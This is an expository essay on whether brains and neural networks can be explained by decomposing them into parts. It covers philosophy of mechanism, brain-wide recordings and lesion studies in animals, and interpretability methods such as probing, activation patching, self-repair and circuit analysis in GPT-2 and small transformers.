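*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) uses the history of research on language to illustrate how such explanations develop. In 1861 Paul Broca assigned articulate speech to one area at the front of the brain. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and assigned them to different areas. Both accounts were too simple, but each gave later researchers something definite to correct. The corrections often involve feedback, where later stages of a process affect earlier ones. Bechtel and Richardson call the resulting picture an integrated system.

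They regard both strategies as fallible, and strong integration threatens both. Decomposition fails if a part depends so heavily on its neighbours that studying it in isolation reveals little about its role in the intact system. Localisation can fail even when researchers have the right list of operations, because several parts may perform one operation jointly. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, examines the worries that these pathways lack a nearly decomposable structure and that they behave in ways their isolated parts would not reveal. It rejects both worries, partly on the grounds that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to require.

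The philosopher William Wimsatt points out in *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error* that someone who knows how a heuristic works can often predict where it will fail. Decomposition is a heuristic, and it should be least reliable where the connections between the supposed parts are about as strong as the connections inside them.

Wimsatt's *Complexity and Organization* (1974) raised a further difficulty. Biologists describe an organism from several perspectives, such as its anatomy or its physiology, and these can divide it into parts with different boundaries. *Parts as proxies* (2014) gives the fight-or-flight response as a likely example of a function that doesn't follow the boundaries between an organism's parts.

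Suppose that, in the four-room example, rooms 1 and 3 share one electrical circuit and rooms 2 and 4 share another. Someone studying heat would group room 1 with room 2, while an electrician would group it with room 3. Both groupings are right, but if every room has an electric heater, anyone who wants to explain the temperatures after a fuse blows will need both.

Both groupings consist of the four individual rooms, so a defender of a single correct decomposition could reply that the rooms are the real parts. But dividing the building that way gives up the main benefit of dividing it, which is being able to study each part separately. Heat flows quickly between rooms 1 and 2, so nobody can predict the temperature of room 1 for long without considering room 2. The equivalent in a brain would be treating every cell as a separate part. Artificial networks raise a similar problem, because the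 features they learn may not correspond to individual neurons.

Wimsatt developed these ideas partly in response to the ecologist Richard Levins, who distinguished "composed" systems from "evolved" ones. An engineer's circuit is composed, because engineers can learn everything relevant about each component by testing it alone. The subsystems of an evolved system have changed together over time, and it may be hard even to decide what they are. Brains evolved, but not every part of a brain is necessarily hard to separate, so researchers have to check case by case.

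### A map of mice making decisions

Physical distance is a poor guide to where a brain's subsystems begin and end. Simon noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong, specific interactions between distant places. Even so, neuroscientists tend to treat anatomical regions as the brain's parts. Until recently, most recorded from only a few regions at a time, which they chose because earlier work suggested those regions were important.

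The International Brain Laboratory tried to avoid that bias by recording from almost the whole brain during one task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel with its front paws to move the pattern to the centre. It received a drop of water if it turned the wheel correctly, and heard a burst of noise and had to wait two seconds if it didn't. The mice chose correctly about 81% of the time.

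The team inserted thin probes 699 times and reached 279 brain regions. They report 621,733 neurons, but that figure includes signals that mix several cells. Only 75,708 passed their tests for a single, well-isolated neuron, and the main analyses used 62,857 of these, from 201 regions.

Information about the pattern on the screen was the most localized. Signals that distinguished left from right appeared after about 34 milliseconds in the visual thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, and after about 42 in the primary visual cortex. They appeared in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120 milliseconds. When the team compared trials that differed only in the side of the pattern, just 0.5% of neurons responded differently.

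Signals of the mouse's choice were more widespread. In the last tenth of a second before the wheel moved, 4% of neurons fired differently for left and right turns. Some of the strongest signals were in the hindbrain, midbrain and cerebellum, although a lot of earlier research on decisions had concentrated on the cortex. The team could read the speed of the wheel from activity in 163 of the 201 regions, and could tell from activity in nearly all 201 whether the mouse had just received a reward.

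The visual pattern is only relatively local, since a more sensitive method that pooled neurons from all the mice found traces of it in 104 regions. Even so, a signal that starts in a few visual areas is very different from one that appears almost everywhere at once.

### Why widespread activity is weak evidence of a widespread mechanism

A region's activity can track the wheel even if the region does nothing to turn it, so these results don't show that all 163 regions control the wheel. When a mouse turns the wheel, its paws feel pressure and the pattern on the screen moves. The mouse may also become more alert, and its motor areas may send copies of their commands to other regions. Any of these could produce such activity. Similarly, much of the apparent response to reward may reflect tongue movement, because during rewards many regions showed a rhythm of about 10 cycles per second that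 closely followed the mouse's licking.

van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, makes the general point with a car. The needle on the speedometer predicts the car's speed very accurately, but it is no part of the mechanism that moves the car. Someone could build an excellent predictor from the needle and still know nothing about engines.

The choice signals are harder to dismiss. They came before the wheel moved, so the movement's effects on the senses cannot explain them, and the team controlled for the side of the pattern. But some of these signals could still be copies of a command that formed elsewhere. Meshulam and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the different systems make specific contributions to the decision, but they conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems produces the behaviour.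 Recordings alone cannot support that conclusion. They can establish that information about a choice reaches the cerebellum, but testing whether the choice depends on the cerebellum requires interfering with it. Researchers have sometimes silenced regions with clear decision signals and seen little change in behaviour, though other regions may have compensated.

The map is also limited as a test of near-decomposability, which concerns how strongly regions affect one another. The team looked for such effects using Granger causality, which gave mixed results on the microchip. They found links between regions in all the major divisions of the brain, most of them running in both directions. But they used at most two probes in a session, so the map combines many partial views from different animals and days. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang,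 Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe a probe with four times the recording capacity of its predecessor. Using two of them, they could read a mouse's licking movements from more than 20 regions. Better probes will show more of the coordination between regions, but they won't solve the speedometer problem.

### Is the brain too entangled?

Some neuroscientists think explaining the brain region by region is the wrong approach, and this view has a long history. *From Action to Cognition* describes how Karl Lashley removed parts of rats' brains and concluded that the amount of cortex removed mattered more than its location.

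The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa gives a modern version of the argument in The Brains Blog's *Emergence in the brain, Part I* (2023). Suppose several brain regions, each with its own function, together perform a function F. If the brain is nearly decomposable, researchers can work out F by studying the regions' functions separately. Pessoa thinks this may often be impossible. His example is fear extinction, in which an animal that has learnt to fear a light followed by a shock loses that fear once the shocks no longer come. Researchers might study every region involved, one at a time, and still not discover how this happens.

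An early model of fear extinction gave each brain region a single job. The thalamus relayed the visual signal from the light, the hippocampus supplied the context, the amygdala produced the fear, and the medial prefrontal cortex suppressed it. Later research added many more regions and found that the amygdala also sends signals back to the prefrontal cortex, so neither simply controls the other.

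In *Emergence in the brain, Part II*, on The Brains Blog, Pessoa goes further and suggests that some regions have no well-defined function of their own. One frontal and one parietal area stay active while a monkey remembers where to look. Their activity is so closely linked that the researchers who studied them proposed treating the pair as a single functional unit. Pessoa also has brain-imaging evidence that one region can take part in many functions. According to a review of his book for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, he therefore prefers to describe a region's "functional profile", which can change with the task.

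Pessoa's examples are a serious problem for anyone who expects each region to have one function, but much less of a problem for mechanistic explanation, because a mechanism's parts don't have to be in one place or influence each other in only one direction.

A simple model of two areas that keep each other active makes this clearer. Let x and y be their levels of activity. Each area loses activity at a rate of 1 when it is alone, and excites the other with strength w:

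dx/dt = −x + wy

dy/dt = −y + wx

Adding the equations shows that the two areas' total activity decays at a rate of 1 − w. An isolated area loses half its activity in about 0.7 units of time. If w is 0.9, the pair takes about 6.9 units, ten times as long. This slower decay is a property of the pair, as Pessoa would expect, and the two areas are far from nearly decomposable. Yet we can explain it by describing what each area does and how they connect. Wimsatt makes the same point about an electronic oscillator. None of its components oscillates alone, but engineers can calculate its frequency from the components and the wiring.

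Real brains are harder to study one part at a time, because isolating a part may change how it behaves. Wedgwood, McGivern and Harris (2026), in *Identifying and investigating emergent behaviour in neural systems*, distinguish two claims that people often confuse: that we can derive what a system does from its components, and that we can learn enough about those components by studying them in relative isolation. They think the first can be true when the second is false. For example, rat brain cells growing in three dimensions formed bundles of fibres that cells growing in a flat layer did not, mainly because the cells in the flat layer interacted more with the dish and the fluid than with one another. Researchers can still explain the bundles in terms of cells, but they have to study the cells in the right surroundings.

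There is also evidence that heavily connected regions can do different jobs. Bechtel points to a well-known map of the macaque's visual system, with 32 regions and roughly 300 connections between them, about a third of all those possible. Most of the connections run in both directions. Recordings nevertheless suggest that some regions specialise in colour and others in shape or movement.

In *Not Every Thing Must Go*, Boone, Van Rooy and De Brigard reply to Pessoa with the example of shivering. When the body cools, signals from temperature sensors cause part of the hypothalamus to stop inhibiting a pathway to the muscles. The muscles contract and produce heat, and when the body warms up, the hypothalamus inhibits the pathway again. The causes form a loop, but researchers learned how it works by finding out what each part does.

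Shivering is an easier case than the monkey's memory. A body warms up much more slowly than a neuron responds, so researchers can study the hypothalamus for a short time while treating body temperature as fixed, which is an example of Simon's short-run independence. They can't do this with two brain areas that exchange signals many times during a single delay. The shivering example shows that feedback does not always prevent decomposition, but not how well decomposition works when the feedback is fast and strong.

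Boone and colleagues also think Pessoa expects too much of decomposition. We may be able to explain what a whole does in terms of its parts even if we couldn't have predicted it from them. A mechanic may need many tests to find out why a car has broken down, even though the car's parts can explain the fault. Each part's function also need not resemble the function of the whole. Researchers already describe some of the smaller steps in fear extinction, such as dopamine neurons reducing inhibition in the amygdala, and none of these steps looks like "unlearning a fear" on its own.

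Pessoa anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that scientists might one day divide lasting activity into simpler operations that single regions perform, but he doubts that the approach will succeed in general. Boone and colleagues accept that a brain's subunits may not correspond directly to behaviour, and they consider it an open question whether anyone will find concepts that connect the small operations to the large ones. The remaining disagreement is largely about what future research will find.

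Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, pursue Silberstein's complaint about stretching the word "mechanism". They define mechanistic explanation by decomposition and localisation, and argue that neuroscience already contains explanations that use neither, so mechanists must stretch the definition or admit exceptions. Bechtel's integrated systems do stretch it, since the parts no longer have to work independently, only to make different contributions. That seems harmless as long as researchers can identify those contributions and leave most of the brain out of the account. If explaining fear extinction required the state of every neuron, it would still be correct to call the brain a distributed mechanism, but researchers could not give a partial explanation.

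## How do researchers tell which parts are relevant?

To explain fear extinction without describing the whole brain, researchers must be able to tell which parts to leave out. Philosophers call a part constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if it belongs to the mechanism for that phenomenon. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for constitutive relevance, called mutual manipulability. Under this test, a part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes the part.

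The fly's compass neurons pass this test. Using light to move their patch of activity changes the fly's heading signal, and turning the fly moves the patch.

The brain's blood supply seems to pass the test too, since thinking depends on it and also increases it, but it doesn't explain how anyone thinks. A stricter test would require that changing a part has a specific effect. Moving the patch a quarter of the way round the ring should shift the fly's estimate of its heading by 90 degrees, whereas reducing the blood supply just makes everything work worse.

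### Can anyone change a whole without changing its parts?

The test depends on what "changing" means, and Craver took his answer from another philosopher, James Woodward. In Woodward's account, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y in at least some circumstances. The intervention must override whatever normally controls X, affect Y only through X, and not coincide with other causes of Y. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't start one, so the needle is not a cause of the storm.

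Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that mutual manipulability cannot meet these conditions. The fly's heading signal consists of the activity of its compass neurons, so anything that changes the signal also changes some of those neurons directly. An intervention on the whole therefore always affects parts directly and not only through the whole, which Woodward's conditions forbid. Philosophers call such interventions "fat-handed" because they resemble pressing a piano key with a finger so wide that it also hits the neighbouring keys.

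Larger things often affect smaller ones, but examples in which the two are separate don't answer the objection, because the heading signal is not separate from the compass neurons. *Causal Explanation from a Conceptual Engineering Perspective* (Lee and Ross, 2026) uses Woodward's account to defend explanations that cite larger causes, such as explaining depression by stressful life events, but a stressful event is separate from the brain it affects.

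Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich answered it in 2021 by giving up the idea that anyone intervenes on a whole. In practice, a neuroscientist turns the fly and records its neurons, or stimulates the neurons and records what happens next. Turning the fly changes the mechanism's input. A part is relevant if it lies on a causal path from the input to the output, and every step on that path can meet Woodward's conditions.

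Other replies keep more of the original test. Beate Krickel points out that phenomena take time, so an early stage can affect a part, which then affects a later stage. Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini treat the problem raised by the objection as evidence. If researchers try many ways of changing the phenomenon and always change certain parts too, the best explanation may be that the phenomenon consists of what those parts do.

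Craver, Glennan and Povich's version fits laboratory practice best. It also rules out the speedometer needle, which responds to the accelerator but doesn't affect the car. To show that a part is on the path to the output, researchers have to intervene on that part.

### Information that a system contains but may not use

Correlation is the weakest evidence of relevance. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. Some places matched by chance because the scanner measured so many, and the analysis did not correct for this.

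*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result with the language model BERT. The experimenters gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than chance. This is possible because even a random network's activations retain traces of its input words, and the probe can learn which traces go with praise.

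Researchers can get a baseline by running the same analysis on a randomised copy of a network. But even a result far above the baseline shows only that the information is present. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between information that someone can decode from a system and information that the system's later computations use. In research they cite on human vision, scientists could decode a picture's category from broad areas of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. Language models also encode linguistic properties that they don't need for the task they learned. To show that a system uses some information, researchers have to remove or alter it and check that the system's behaviour changes as expected.

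### Silencing part of a songbird's brain

Ablation is stronger evidence because it is an intervention, but the microchip experiments showed that a part can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. Silencing a brain area creates a further problem because it suddenly deprives other areas of their usual input.

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues demonstrated this in zebra finches in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015). An area called HVC controls the timing of the finch's learned song, and another area, Nif, excites HVC. The team destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When the birds started singing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before. In five other birds, the team silenced Nif temporarily with a drug. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into something like the babbling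 of a young bird, so silencing Nif briefly appeared to disrupt the song more than destroying it.

The drug might have leaked into HVC, which would break Woodward's rule that an intervention must work only through its target. To check, the team injected five birds with the same dose less than a millimetre above Nif, closer to HVC, and their songs did not change.

The team then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. In four of the 11 birds, they destroyed more than 80% of Nif, and HVC's activity dropped at once. These birds sang again after a little over an hour on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. By the second day, their songs were back to normal and HVC's activity during song had largely recovered. Across all 11 birds, HVC's activity changed more when the damage to Nif was greater.

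So destroying Nif did disrupt song, but only for the first day or so after surgery, when birds don't usually sing. Otchy and colleagues suggest that without Nif, HVC's neurons fell short of the voltage they need to fire, then adjusted their own excitability until they could reach it. The researchers simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons sets off the next. Without Nif, activity travelled along the chain more slowly and often stopped partway. The real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more songs early before recovering.

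The results for rats were similar. Five rats had learned to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart, and temporarily silencing a small part of the motor cortex ruined their performance. In an earlier study, rats with much larger permanent lesions still had the skill when researchers tested them 5 to 10 days later. They had no chance to practise in between, so they couldn't have relearned it. One rat went through both procedures, and only the silencing impaired its performance.

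Otchy and colleagues call a part "instructive" if it supplies information or computation that a behaviour requires and no other part can supply. A part is "permissive" if the behaviour only requires it to be active at the time. They conclude that Nif is permissive for song. Whether Nif belongs to the mechanism depends on the phenomenon being explained. An explanation of how HVC's neurons reach firing threshold in an intact bird should include Nif, but an explanation of where the song's pattern is stored can leave it out.

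*Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised that temporary and permanent damage had different effects. He thinks any one manipulation of such a dynamic system may reveal only part of how it works. Permanent damage can mislead too. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that permanently muting a large fraction of the inhibitory neurons in HVC disrupted birds' songs for 30 to 90 days. The songs then returned almost to the original, though some of HVC's activity stayed abnormal. The muted neurons are part of the circuit that produces the song, so recovery doesn't prove that the lost part was unimportant.

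### When two parts do the same job

Ablation can also make an important part look irrelevant. Suppose a system's output is max(a, b), the larger of two signals, and both signals are 1. If we remove a by setting it to 0, the output is still max(0, 1) = 1, and the same is true if we remove b instead. If we remove both, the output falls to 0. Someone who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters, though together they produce the entire output.

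Animal brains have backups like this. Two brain areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, connect separately to the circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, explains that animals that permanently lose one of these areas have only temporary trouble making rapid eye movements, while those that lose both have lasting trouble.

Woodward's account can handle redundancy because it only requires X to make a difference in some circumstances. When b is 0, removing a changes the output from 1 to 0. In practice, finding the right circumstances is hard. Removing a third signal, c, that never influences the output would also have no effect, so researchers cannot distinguish a from c by ablating one signal at a time. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296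 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

### Activation patching

Researchers who ablate part of a network must choose a replacement for its normal activity. In activation patching, they use the part's activity on a different input. For example, they might give GPT-2 small a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, stopping just before the recipient's name. The next word should be "Mary". In a corrupted version, Mary gives the drink, so the next word should be "John". The researchers save one head's activity from the clean run and insert it into the corrupted run. If that head helps the model pick out the recipient, the model's answer should shift back towards "Mary".

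They can measure the output as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The normalised patching score is then

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the output is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 2 after patching. The score is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch restored three-quarters of the difference. A score of 0 means the patch restored none of it, and 1 means all of it.

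Patching can find redundant parts that single ablations miss. In the max(a, b) example, let both signals be 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run. Inserting the clean value of a into the corrupted run gives max(1, 0) = 1, a perfect score. But if the output were min(a, b), the smaller of the two signals, the same patch would give min(1, 0) = 0 and a score of 0, even though removing a from the clean run would destroy the output. It is therefore worth patching in both directions, clean to corrupted and corrupted to clean.

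Hu and colleagues warn that patching results can also depend on how researchers corrupt the input and measure the output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 when a statement is true and 2 when it is false. On the paper's scale, 6 is a dose of +1, 2 is a dose of −1, and the midpoint of 4, which favours neither answer, is a dose of 0. Setting the neuron to zero, a common way to "remove" it, gives a dose of −2, which would push the model further towards "false" than a real false statement does.

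### How mice keep a plan in mind

The best evidence of what a part does comes from interventions for which rival accounts of its role predict different results, because even a reliable effect on the output doesn't reveal that role. Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) carried out a series of such interventions in mice.

The mice used their whiskers to feel where an object was, waited a moment, then licked left or right to report its position. During the wait, the firing of neurons in a planning area on both sides of the brain predicted which way the mouse would lick. Hu and colleagues list three possible explanations: one side might maintain the plan on its own, both sides might hold redundant copies, or each side might depend on the other.

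Li and colleagues used a laser to silence one side briefly. Janelia Research Campus' *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016) reports that the activity then returned to exactly where it would have been without the interruption. Existing models couldn't reproduce this, because in them activity picked up where it had left off and stayed behind. When the team silenced both sides, activity recovered poorly and the mice performed badly. When they cut the connection between the sides and silenced one, that side could no longer recover, even though the other was undisturbed.

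Together, these results suggest that each side can hold the plan alone and can also restore it in the other. No single experiment would have been enough to show this. For example, the mice performed well after briefly losing one side, which by itself could have meant that the area was unnecessary.

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) later found that this account does not fit every mouse. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, they recorded from both sides at once while silencing one. In many mice, each side kept the plan while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left side also wiped out the plan on the right, but silencing the right hardly affected the left. These mice had felt the object with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left side of the brain. When the team trained other mice to use their left whiskers, the asymmetry reversed.

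On average, the mice chose correctly 77.3% of the time after one side was silenced, compared with 83.9% normally. Recovery was best when the undisturbed side had kept the plan during the silencing. An explanation based on the average mouse could therefore be wrong about a particular mouse, and an animal's training can affect what a part of its brain does.

### Self-repair in language models

Language models can also withstand damage, even though their weights stay fixed afterward. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training and might therefore encourage backups.

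*Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) looked for the heads responsible for self-repair in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers ablated all three, two heads that normally oppose the correct answer accounted for 39% of the compensation. Some other heads had done little harm before the ablation but began to help after it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several models and on ordinary text, but it was imperfect and noisy, and it varied from head to head.

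These early studies showed that self-repair happens, but left unclear how to find the backups and whether they really switch on. Two studies from 2026 address these questions.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the name movers again. Removing all three changes the model's preference for the correct name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

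Gong and colleagues find backups by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. In the max(a, b) example, a's effect grows from 0 to 1 once b is removed, while c's stays at 0. If we pick a known backup and another head at random, the method ranks the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When the team instead removes groups of three other heads whose removal does similar damage, the 94% falls to about 40%, so the backups are specific to the name movers.

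They also removed the name movers. To stop the heads their method had found from responding to the removal, they froze those heads at their normal outputs. The model's preference for the correct name dropped sharply, which is good evidence that these heads are the ones that compensate.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each, one or two "core" neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of just removing the core, the team changed its dose λ in steps and measured how much each later component contributed to the correct answer. Within the normal range, from +1 to −1, the contribution followed a nearly straight line:

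E = own + γλ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model, where λ is 1, the component contributes −2, so it works against the correct answer. When λ is 0 it contributes 1, and when λ is −1 it contributes 4. The component follows the same rule throughout, though someone who saw only the −2 and the 4 might think a backup had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight.

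Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. The team chose components whose outputs are linked to words about truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere in the models.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If own is 3 and γ is −3, the component contributes 0 in the intact model and 3 when the dose is 0. It is a counterweight, but it looks like a dormant backup because its two terms cancel in the intact model. Gong and colleagues' method would find the component whether it was a counterweight or a backup, and only the intermediate doses could show whether it had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in the name-mover circuit. Seven followed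 the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. The other three did not follow it, so counterweights may not explain all self-repair.

### From observation to mechanism

Hu and colleagues organise these lessons into five principles, preceded by a preliminary one numbered 0. The preliminary principle is to ask how much a finding depends on how it was measured. The first of the five is to treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons, heads or whole populations, as a hypothesis. The second is to distinguish information a system contains from information it uses. The third is to distinguish showing that a part matters from explaining what it does. The fourth is to work out how the parts' roles depend on one another. The fifth is to see what stays the same in other conditions or networks, and to revise earlier answers to fit.

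Little of this is new to neuroscientists, and Hu and colleagues draw much of it from the history of neuroscience. They report no new experiments and set no thresholds, such as the share of a behaviour that a proposed mechanism must account for.

The third principle is probably the most useful, because it is easy to stop investigating once an ablation has changed the output. Craver's test has a similar limit. Researchers can use it to show that a part belongs to a mechanism, but not what the part does there. The disagreement about backups and counterweights is about what the parts do, and ablating heads one at a time could not have settled it. The first principle also applies, because Gong and colleagues studied whole attention heads while Ahmad and colleagues mostly studied smaller components, which might explain some of the difference.

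The principles are more useful for finding a gap in an argument than for filling it. Li and colleagues knew which experiments to do next because a theorist had built a model with two connected modules that predicted what would happen if they silenced both sides. A checklist of principles could not have supplied that model. Even when an explanation satisfies every principle, other explanations may fit the results of the same interventions.

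## What have partial explanations of language models achieved?

The name movers that Gong and colleagues removed belong to a circuit in GPT-2 small that researchers have studied since 2022. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the model completes one type of sentence. In their example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. As far as they knew, this was the largest attempt yet to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish.

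A model can get the right answer by listing the names, dropping the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that together do roughly this.

The process starts at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads also signal that "John" is a repeat, but they depend on previous token heads earlier in the model. Those earlier heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, "went". The induction heads then use this information to attend from the second "John" to "went".

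At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") pick up this signal and pass it to the name movers. A name mover copies whichever name it attends to into the output. The signal makes the name movers attend less to "John", so they mostly copy "Mary". Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from giving a wrong name too high a probability. The seventh group is the backup name movers, which take over when the name movers are missing.

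Wang and colleagues tested several of these roles separately. They calculated what each name mover would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the signal about "John" consists mainly of the name's position, not the name itself. Altering the position in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads did at least 88% as much damage as altering the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names but keeping their positions did less than 8% as much.

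### What the circuit captures

The team generated their sentences from 15 templates. The whole model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average margin of 3.56. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The average margin fell by 0.46, to 87% of the whole model's. Researchers call this kind of match faithfulness.

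The 87% covers only the choice between two names. The circuit doesn't have to explain what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, because an average still carries that information. The team also left the model's MLP layers running. These layers make up much of a transformer and process the information at each position separately. When the researchers removed every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

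A circuit can also get a high faithfulness score while missing parts of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler circuit without the backups and the negative name movers, and it came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than their own circuit did. They therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checking whether performance fell equally in both. It did when they removed heads at random or a whole group at once. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found some for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original preference, which means the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

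The circuit did lead to a useful prediction. If the model works by detecting repeats, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When the team inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting an extra mention of "John" instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but their explanation does predict the contrast between the two insertions.

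Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backups, but McGrath and colleagues later found self-repair in models trained without it. The 87% figure also depends on what replaces the missing heads. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. The toolkit therefore reports several checks instead of one score.

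*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small is 79.7% accurate on the task, far below 99.3%. The two figures probably differ because of how answers were scored, since a model can give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" and still give some other word a higher probability than both. An explanation of how the model ranks one name above the other doesn't have to explain why another word sometimes ranks first.

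The circuit is now too well known to be a good test for AI agents that do interpretability research. Researchers who build these agents would like to test them on a case with a known answer. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 can describe the circuit when asked, including the numbers of some of the heads. An agent built on such a model might give the right answer from memory, without doing any research.

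### Two ways to add

The most complete explanations are of small networks that do a single task. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies small transformers that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

The networks turn each number into an angle, as a clock face does, and add the angles. They do this with two identities from school trigonometry, as *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also sets out:

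cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On the clock, 9 is at 270 degrees, where the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. The 5 is at 150 degrees, where the cosine is about −0.87 and the sine is 0.5. The first identity gives a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.

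The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a little noise could make the network choose one of them instead. Real networks solve this by using several clocks that turn at different speeds. Suppose a second clock turns 150 degrees for each hour instead of 30. The correct answer scores 1 again, but 1 and 3 now score −0.87. When the two clocks' scores are added, the correct answer has a total of 2 and no other answer has more than 1.

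Nanda and colleagues say that they fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. They checked it by examining the networks' weights and activations and by removing particular frequencies, which correspond to the clocks' speeds. They also used it to explain grokking, in which networks like these memorise their training examples and then, much later, seem to start getting unseen sums right all at once. They measured the algorithm's progress inside the network and found that it grows gradually while performance on unseen sums still looks poor, and that the network later removes what it memorised.

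*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies found different circuits even for this simple task when they changed the training settings, but it argues that one abstract algorithm unites them. Evidence from a very different kind of network gives that argument some support. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to add numbers represented by pictures, and the generator learned to combine periodic features by the same identities. The study analysed the mechanism only in the simplest setting, where each number always has the same picture.

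Language models, which learn arithmetic alongside everything else, appear to do it quite differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) proposes that they use a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each promote certain answers when the numbers fit a simple pattern. One neuron promotes results between 4 and 6. The numbers it promotes most include "5" and "05", but also "948" and "891", which have no obvious connection with that range.

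To see how such rules could combine, suppose a model has to add 47 and 36. One rule gives a point to answers in the eighties, based on the rough size of the numbers. A second gives a point to answers that end in 3, because the numbers end in 7 and 6. A third gives a point to odd answers, because one number is odd and the other even. The right answer, 83, gets three points, while 81 and 73 get two each. If the second rule were missing, all five odd numbers in the eighties would tie. A model like this could get most sums right and a few slightly wrong, without any single faulty step causing the errors.

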